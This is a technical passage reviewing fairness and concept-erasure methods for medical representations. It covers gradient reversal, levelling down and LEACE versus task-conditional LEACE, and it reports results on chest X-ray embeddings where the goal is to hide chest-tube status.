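Removing information about sex more thoroughly lowered accuracy further. The team also tried 51 configurations of several methods on edema at its original prevalence, with one training run each. An erasure method called Obliviator reduced the best probe's score for sex to between 0.50 and 0.51, but AUROC for edema fell from 0.84 to about 0.75. Releasing an altered risk score instead of a representation hid sex about as well and kept the AUROC at about 0.83.

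### Fair predictions from representations that still reveal A

The team had first tried gradient reversal on the X-rays, using both the standard version and one that takes the diagnosis into account. They tested eight strengths with five training runs each, and neither version removed the information about sex from Z. On edema, probes could still predict sex with an AUROC of about 0.95, even though the standard version's equalized-odds gap was only 0.03. The smaller gaps that earlier studies found with gradient reversal may therefore have come from changes in the predictions, while most of the demographic information stayed in Z.

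In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) found the same problem on a much larger scale. They trained about 225,000 models to test eight methods on six datasets. They probed each representation using AutoML, software that automatically searches many types of model and settings for the best predictor, running it about 110,000 times in total.

The methods distributed positive predictions about equally fairly but differed greatly in how well they hid the attribute. With a high enough weight on fairness, AutoML predicted the attribute little better than chance for methods that add random noise to Z or round it to a few possible values, including the variational fair autoencoder. For LFR, gradient reversal and two other methods that use neither noise nor rounding, AutoML predicted the attribute well above chance at many or all weights. On data about reoffending,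 the gradient-reversal model made fair predictions from a representation that still revealed the attribute.

Cerrato and colleagues offer a theoretical reason. If each layer of a network turns different inputs into different outputs, the patient data X can in principle be recovered from the representation Z, so Z contains everything that X reveals about the protected attribute A. With noise or rounding, different patients can end up with the same Z, and X can no longer be fully recovered. The proof is too broad because it omits weights that give different patients the same Z even without noise, as happens when all the weights are zero. The experimental result does not depend on the proof.

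A method can look fair without hiding sex or race, because when the attribute and the outcome are linked, a weak predictor produces smaller gaps between groups than a good one. The choice of decision threshold can also shrink the gaps. On the income data in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, the marginally invariant model had an equalized-odds gap of 0.40 at the threshold chosen on validation data. The gap was only 0.06 at a threshold of 0.5, because the model then predicted a high income for very few people.

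### Test patients like the training patients

Better erasure would not solve the underlying problem. As the section on brain scans described, *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* showed that removal cannot be both effective and harmless if the test patients come from the same population as the training patients, because any information that helped in training would also help in testing.

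The argument assumes unlimited training data. With few patients, an ordinary model may pick up useless demographic features by chance, and removing them could help even in the same population. The team doubts this matters for large networks trained on large datasets.

They checked the result with 660 training runs on the same 11 combinations of dataset and attribute as in the study of mislabelled scans. When training and test images came from the same population, adding an adversary left accuracy about the same or made it worse, in both groups and in every combination. Accuracy fell most where the attribute was hardest to predict from the image. They suggest that weak traces of the attribute are harder to separate from signs of disease, so the adversary removes both.

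The team then biased the training data and tested on the original images. The adversary did little to offset wrong labels and helped with corrupted images only where the attribute was easy to predict (see the section on health-care cost). It also helped little when the team deleted half of one group's positive images, which made the disease seem rarer in that group. This weakens the case that removing information about the attribute can correct a link created by how researchers recruited patients. A class-conditional version showed the same pattern. But the team used the same training settings for all 11 combinations, so the adversary may have been too strong for some of them.

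*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* suggests that, once an expert has judged which links between the attribute and the data are unfair, the fairest model is the one that would perform best on a hypothetical dataset without those links. Fairness is then judged by performance on a different population, where removing information about the attribute might help. This standard is hard to test, because developers who had an unbiased dataset could train on it.

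### Levelling down

Some developers might accept worse predictions to make them equal across groups. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) object to such levelling down in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. Suppose a model finds 90 of 100 ill patients in one group and 70 of 100 in another. Raising the threshold for the first group until the model finds only 70 there too would make the rates equal, but it would leave 20 more patients undiagnosed and benefit nobody.

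It would be different if a clinic had too few places and gave some of the first group's places to the second, because the second group would gain from the first group's loss. Mittelstadt and colleagues think that levelling down can rarely be justified and that the objection to it is especially clear in medicine, where accurate predictions are valuable in themselves. They blame the habit of measuring fairness only by the differences between groups, since such measures give the same score whether the groups do equally well or equally badly.

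They propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead. If the minimum were 85% of ill patients found, the developers would leave the first group's threshold alone and lower the second group's until the model found 85% of its ill patients. This is better than equalizing both groups at 70%, but the lower threshold would also flag more well patients in the second group, so the right minimum depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Performance fell for almost all groups in the Stanford records, so the problem also occurs in real data.

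Marginal invariance can do more harm than levelling down usually does. In the table with prevalences of 10% and 30%, flagging 20% of both groups causes 100 false alarms in the lower-prevalence group and 100 missed cases in the higher-prevalence group. Without the parity requirement, the same model makes none of these errors.

### The case for hiding the attribute anyway

Defenders of these methods can reply that demographic information need not be removed completely, and *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* partly supports this. The ordinary models in its experiments encoded more demographic information than they needed, and the team recommends reducing it to the smallest amount compatible with accurate and fair predictions. They prefer class-conditional invariance and would generally avoid marginal invariance unless prevalence is nearly equal across groups. On edema, a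 moderate weight of 0.5 on marginal invariance reduced the equalized-odds gap to 0.02 with almost no loss of AUROC, but the calibration gap grew from 0.01 to 0.06.

McNamara and colleagues offer a stronger reply, arguing that fair representation learning solves a different problem from making one set of decisions fair. It suits the two-party arrangement behind LFR when the impartial party does not trust the vendor with the protected attribute. They prove a limit on how unfair any later use of the cleaned data can be. The drawback, which they call the "cost of mistrust", is that the same restrictions apply to users who would have treated people fairly anyway.

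In the Dutch data, the gap in positive predictions between men and women fell to less than 1 percentage point whether the team aligned only the final scores or the whole representation. Aligning only the scores gave an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.71 for aligning the whole representation. A hospital that needs one set of predictions with equal positive rates would therefore lose much less predictive performance by adjusting the scores. Cerrato and colleagues regard safe sharing as the one advantage of fair representation learning over other fairness methods.

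This defence works only if the representation hides the attribute from the strongest model any user might train, and many of the methods Cerrato and colleagues tested did not. The representation also has to protect people in tasks nobody planned for. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (2024) tested this on Heritage Health data, among others. On tasks only weakly related to the training label, representations meant to be fair sometimes produced larger gaps in positive predictions than a baseline with no fairness method. LAFTR had narrowed the gaps in error rates on similar tasks, so the benefit seems to depend on the task and the fairness measure.

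Within a hospital, mistrust of the people who will use a representation is a weak reason to remove sex or race from it, because staff and software can usually look up a patient's sex and often their race in the record. It is a stronger reason when a hospital sends embeddings to an outside company that receives nothing else about the patients.

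## Erasing treatment history from shared X-ray embeddings

Hospitals in joint research projects can share embeddings instead of scans, which saves storage and computing time. But the embeddings may reveal more about patients than the project needs. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) simulates a hospital that shares embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). The hospital wants to hide whether the patient had a chest tube, which drains air from around the lung, because a tube reveals past invasive treatment.

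### Editing embeddings instead of retraining the model

Adversarial training requires retraining the network that computes Z, but a hospital can instead edit each finished embedding before sharing it. Researchers call this concept erasure and the editing formula an eraser.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) described an early eraser, iterative nullspace projection, in *Null It Out*. It has three steps:

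1. Train a linear classifier to predict the protected attribute A from Z. The classifier scores each patient by a weighted sum, w·Z.
2. Replace every Z with Z − (w·Z / w·w) w, which makes that weighted sum zero for everyone.
3. Train a new classifier on the result, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the largest group.

The developers then retrain only the last layer of the predictor. In a test on word embeddings, a linear classifier could perfectly separate words associated with men from words associated with women at first. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

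Each round also discards information that may be useful for other purposes. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, used the method to hide parts of speech, such as noun and verb, in a language model's embeddings. After twenty rounds had removed 360 dimensions, a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by guessing. Their eraser, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), needed to remove only 17 dimensions.

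### Equal averages with the smallest change

LEACE is designed to achieve linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor of A from Z has a lower expected loss than the best prediction that ignores Z, for any convex loss, such as log loss. Belrose and colleagues prove that this holds if and only if the average of Z is the same in every group.

One half of the proof is short. Within each group, a linear predictor's average loss is at least as large as it would be if every patient had the group's average Z. So if the groups have the same average Z, the predictor cannot do better than one that gives every patient the same output.

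Many edits would equalise the averages, and LEACE makes the one with the smallest mean squared change. For two groups, it replaces Z with

Z − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(Z − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

Here δ is the difference between the two groups' average embeddings, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers in Z vary together. The fraction is a group-membership score computed from Z alone, and its average differs by exactly 1 between the groups. Subtracting δ times this score removes the difference in averages.

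The guarantee covers only linear predictors on the data used to fit the eraser. As with the prototypes in LFR, groups with equal averages can still differ in ways that a non-linear model can detect. For new patients, the averages will match only approximately.

Group averages can also be equal across a whole dataset but differ within parts of it. Ravfogel and colleagues warned that embeddings of people's biographies might hide gender overall but still reveal it among nurses. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from embeddings of such biographies, then predicted people's professions from them. The typical gap in true positive rates between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but it rose to 0.158 when they refitted the classifier to the edited embeddings. Recipients of shared embeddings would normally fit a new classifier too.

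### What the diagnosis already reveals

The chest-tube data consist of 19,237 X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand, in which experts marked both pneumothorax and chest tubes.

| | Chest tube | No chest tube |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1,253 | 1,943 |
| No pneumothorax | 170 | 15,871 |

A tube appears in 39% of the images with pneumothorax and 1% of the others, so someone who knows only the diagnosis, Y, can predict the tube with an AUROC of 0.886. No eraser can prevent this if recipients are supposed to learn the diagnosis. He and colleagues therefore count as leakage only what Z reveals about the tube beyond the diagnosis. They measure it by the AUROC for predicting the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

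The attacker could be another hospital in the project. It knows from its own records which of its patients had a tube, so it can train a model to predict this from their edited embeddings and then apply the model to other hospitals' patients. In the stricter version of the test, the attacker also knows every patient's diagnosis.

### Why equal averages can still reveal the tube

In an invented example with 100 patients, the first number in Z is 1 if the patient has pneumothorax and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if the patient has a tube and 0 otherwise.

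| Patients | Number | Original Z | After LEACE | After erasing within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax and tube | 40 | (1, 1) | (0.7, 0.5) | (1, 0.8) |
| Pneumothorax only | 10 | (1, 0) | (1.3, 0.5) | (1, 0.8) |
| Tube only | 10 | (0, 1) | (−0.3, 0.5) | (0, 0.2) |
| Neither | 40 | (0, 0) | (0.3, 0.5) | (0, 0.2) |

After LEACE, the average Z is (0.5, 0.5) both for patients with a tube and for those without. But among patients with pneumothorax, the first coordinate of Z is 0.7 with a tube and 1.3 without, so an attacker who knows the diagnosis can identify every treated patient.

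LEACE also makes diagnosis harder. The first number originally differed by 1 between the two largest groups (both conditions and neither), but after erasure it differs by only 0.4. With the random variation of real embeddings, a linear model would often confuse the two groups.

This happens with any eraser that equalises the overall averages, because the covariance between Z and the tube has three parts:

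Cov(Z, A) = (1 − π)c₀ + πc₁ + π(1 − π)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here π is the share of patients with pneumothorax, and the subscripts 0 and 1 denote patients without and with it. Within each group, c is the covariance between Z and the tube, ρ is the share of patients with a tube, and μ is the average embedding. The last term is the covariance that arises through the diagnosis. LEACE makes the whole sum zero. If the average embedding still differs by diagnosis and tubes are more common with pneumothorax, the last term is not zero, so c₀ and c₁ cannot both be zero, and Z contains information about the tube in at least one diagnosis group. This is the linear version of the conflict between marginal and class-conditional invariance.

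He and colleagues propose an alternative, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), which makes c₀ and c₁ zero and leaves the last term unchanged. In the example, the second number becomes 0.8 for everyone with pneumothorax and 0.2 for everyone else. These are the shares of each group with a tube, so the edited Z reveals no more than the diagnosis does. To fit TC-LEACE, the hospital needs the diagnosis and tube status of its own patients. It can then apply the same formula to every embedding without either label.

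### Results on the X-rays

The main experiment used embeddings of 768 numbers from RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest X-rays from other sources. The team used separate sets of patients to fit the eraser, train the attacker and test the attacker. The attacker was either a linear model or a small neural network, whichever did better on validation data. The table gives AUROCs.

| | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
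|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the embedding alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, linear attacker only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

TC-LEACE recovered about three-quarters of the diagnostic performance that linear models lost with LEACE, and leakage was about the same (95% interval for the difference, −0.021 to 0.014). With embeddings from two other image models, recovery was similar, but leakage was about 0.02 higher than with LEACE.

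Most of the damage from LEACE affected treated patients, as in the invented example. According to the published figures, the linear model's AUROC for distinguishing a treated pneumothorax from an image with neither condition fell from 0.949 to 0.614 with LEACE. For untreated pneumothorax, which doctors most need to find, it fell from 0.886 to 0.808 with LEACE and to 0.854 with TC-LEACE. The smaller drop for untreated patients shows that TC-LEACE did more than preserve the tube, a known shortcut for pneumothorax models. It also preserved other signs of the disease.

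A hospital can estimate how much LEACE will reduce a classifier's performance before using it. If a linear score separates ill from well patients equally well with and without a tube, LEACE multiplies the separation between patients with treated pneumothorax and those with neither pneumothorax nor a tube by 1 − β, where β is the prevalence of pneumothorax among patients with a tube minus its prevalence among those without. In the invented example, β is 0.6, so the separation drops from 1 to 0.4. In the Dunedin data, β is about 0.77. The team used the original embeddings to predict that comparisons between images with and without a tube would contribute 0.146 to the loss in AUROC, and the measured contribution was 0.128.

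TC-LEACE did not reduce leakage to chance even for a linear attacker, partly because the team had only about 100 images with a tube but no pneumothorax to fit the eraser in each round. In a later exploratory analysis, the team fitted the erasers to the embeddings the hospital would release. TC-LEACE then reduced the linear attacker to about chance within both diagnoses, and the neural network attacker reached 0.655, compared with 0.740 after LEACE. This is a reason to fit the eraser on the released data whenever the labels are available.

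### Why both standard audits passed

One common audit trains a linear probe to predict A from the edited embeddings, and the edit passes if the probe does no better than chance. In every run, the probe's AUROC was exactly 0.5 for the patients whose embeddings the team had used to fit LEACE. This was guaranteed, because LEACE makes the average embedding of those patients the same for every value of A, which leaves no linear signal for the probe to learn. The result therefore doesn't show whether A can still be predicted for new patients, by non-linear attackers, or among patients with the same diagnosis.

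Another audit compares the attacker's AUROC with the AUROC available from the diagnosis alone. Here, it missed treatment information that remained in the edited embedding. An attacker given only that embedding reached 0.804, below the 0.886 from the diagnosis alone, but could still distinguish many patients with and without a tube who had the same diagnosis. AUROC compares every patient who had a tube with every patient who did not, and only 20% of those pairs in this dataset share a diagnosis. LEACE lowered the overall figure by disrupting the ranking of patients with different diagnoses.

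An attacker who predicts treatment history better than the diagnosis alone does proves leakage, as with the original embeddings (0.934), but a worse result proves nothing. The overall figure would also lead a hospital to choose the wrong eraser. TC-LEACE looks leakier than LEACE (0.857 compared with 0.804) because it keeps the link to treatment that the diagnosis reveals anyway.

He and colleagues recommend reporting the AUROC of non-linear attackers separately for each diagnosis.

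### Why the neural network lost little

The neural network's AUROC for pneumothorax fell by only 0.021 after LEACE, compared with 0.176 for the linear model. Equal averages limit what a linear model can learn, but a neural network can use patterns that do not affect the averages. It may, for example, use them to detect the tube and correct for the shift that LEACE introduced. After LEACE, the network's pneumothorax scores still predicted the tube with an AUROC of 0.880, compared with 0.569 for the linear model's scores, so the network was still using the link between the tube and pneumothorax.

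A neural network gives an attacker the same advantage, which is why leakage was 0.771 overall but 0.606 for the linear attacker. LEACE therefore mainly harms recipients who use linear models, while an attacker can bypass most of its protection with a neural network. A hospital worried about such attackers also needs controls outside the embedding, such as restricted access and data use agreements.

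### A method that increased leakage

Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues (2023), in *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings*, proposed a different erasure method, which uses linear regression to predict each number in the embedding from the patient's recorded age, sex and race, then subtracts the prediction. On X-rays from Boston, a linear probe's AUROC for sex fell from 0.979 to 0.507, with little change in how well the embeddings predicted disease. The team concluded that predicting protected attributes from the edited embeddings was no longer feasible, but had tested only linear models.

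When He and colleagues used this method to hide the chest tube, a neural network could detect the tube more accurately from the embeddings of all three image models. The AUROC among patients with the same diagnosis rose from 0.877 to 0.944 for RAD-DINO, from 0.814 to 0.880 for a general-purpose model, and from 0.803 to 0.946 for another medical model.

Suppose that Z in the example of 100 patients is a single number, 1 for pneumothorax and 0 otherwise, so it contains no information about the tube beyond the diagnosis. Regressing Z on tube status gives a prediction of 0.8 for patients with a tube and 0.2 for the rest. Subtracting these predictions from Z leaves 0.2 for patients with pneumothorax and a tube, and 0.8 for patients with pneumothorax alone. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can now tell from the embedding who had a tube, because the subtraction added each patient's recorded tube status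 to it.

LEACE cannot add information in this way because it computes each edit from Z alone. The regression method needs the protected attribute for every patient, including new ones. It should do less harm when the attribute is only weakly linked to the diagnosis, because the regression then predicts nearly the same value for everyone. The chest-tube result therefore does not show that the regression method increases leakage of age, sex or race.

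### How far the chest-tube result extends

The medical evidence comes from one pair of labels at one hospital. Only 170 images show a tube without pneumothorax, but comparisons involving them make up about half of the leakage measure. Each of the attacker's validation sets contained one to nine of these images, too few to choose the best attacker by its performance among patients with the same diagnosis. The team chose the pair of labels before the main analysis, but they had already explored the same data with LEACE. They tried only two simple kinds of attacker, so the true leakage could be higher.

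A broader test used 85 pairs of labels, such as smiling and high cheekbones, on celebrity photographs. After LEACE, an attacker who knew one label could still predict the other with an average AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90, depending on the image model. This supports the finding that LEACE leaves much of the leakage in place. TC-LEACE's advantage for linear models was concentrated in the most strongly linked pairs and was not statistically significant across all pairs after correction for multiple tests.

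Radiologists can also see and mark a chest tube on an X-ray, which they can't do with race. He et al. suggest that erasing race or sex from medical embeddings would similarly suppress real differences in prevalence, but they did not test this.

### KINDER and erasure beyond averages

KINDER, the method from Mogharabin and colleagues in the section on clinical notes, is designed to remove group differences that LEACE misses. It replaces Z with hundreds of random cosine features and deletes the directions in which the groups' averages differ. More complex versions also equalise other statistics, such as how the features vary together. Developers can apply KINDER to a finished representation or build it into a network during training.

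If the team estimates the chosen statistics exactly and removes every direction in which they differ between groups, those statistics will be the same in every group. Complete independence from the protected attribute requires stronger assumptions. One proof applies to a simpler projection of Z itself and assumes that each group's embeddings are linear transformations, plus a shift, of a hidden variable with the same distribution in every group. Another assumes that the chosen statistics determine the whole distribution of the cleaned features. Developers would struggle to check either assumption on hospital data.

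He and colleagues prove that the two kinds of invariance also conflict in non-linear models, so even complete independence would not solve the chest-tube problem. Information about the tube can still leak among patients with the same diagnosis, even when the tube and the diagnosis are unrelated. Suppose that pneumothorax and a tube each occur in half of patients, independently, and Z is 1 when a patient has exactly one of them. Z alone reveals nothing about the tube, but Z and the diagnosis together reveal it exactly. Mogharabin and colleagues also describe a version of KINDER that groups patients by both attribute and label, which is closer to what this case requires.

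The researchers tested KINDER on several medical datasets. The table gives averages over three training runs with KINDER built into the network. F1 combines the share of deaths the model detects with the share of its alarms that are correct. The race gap is the average of four fairness gaps. A combined group is defined by several attributes at once, such as race and sex.

| Task | Measure | Without KINDER | With KINDER |
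|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital, intensive-care records | F1 | 41.7 | 46.2 |
| Death in hospital, intensive-care records | Race gap, percentage points | 20.6 | 22.1 |
| Length of intensive-care stay | Average error, days | 2.62 | 2.54 |
| Length of intensive-care stay | Error in worst-served combined group, days | 8.00 | 8.80 |
| Outlining structures in eye images | Overlap with the correct outline | 83.1% | 84.0% |
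| Outlining structures in eye images | Overlap in worst-served combined group | 65.9% | 70.2% |

Overall performance improved on all three tasks, but the fairness results are mixed. In the paper's main results for predicting death, KINDER reduced the race gap from 23.2 to 15.4 points. The average over three runs shows no such improvement, and the gap varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 8.3 points. When the team instead applied KINDER to a finished representation, as a hospital sharing embeddings would, F1 was 43.0, compared with 42.2 for LEACE, a difference within the variation between runs.

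For a representation used to detect glaucoma, KINDER reduced the gap between ethnic groups from 14.2 to 5.9 points, while accuracy fell from 73.6% to 71.6%.

These medical results concern predictions, so they do not show how much group information remained in the representation. The team measured that on tweets, where the most elaborate version they tested reduced a measure of statistical dependence on the writer's dialect to 43% of its original value. The simplest version only reduced it to 98% and hardly changed the difference in average features between dialects. This is hard to reconcile with the theory, under which even the simplest version should make those averages equal.
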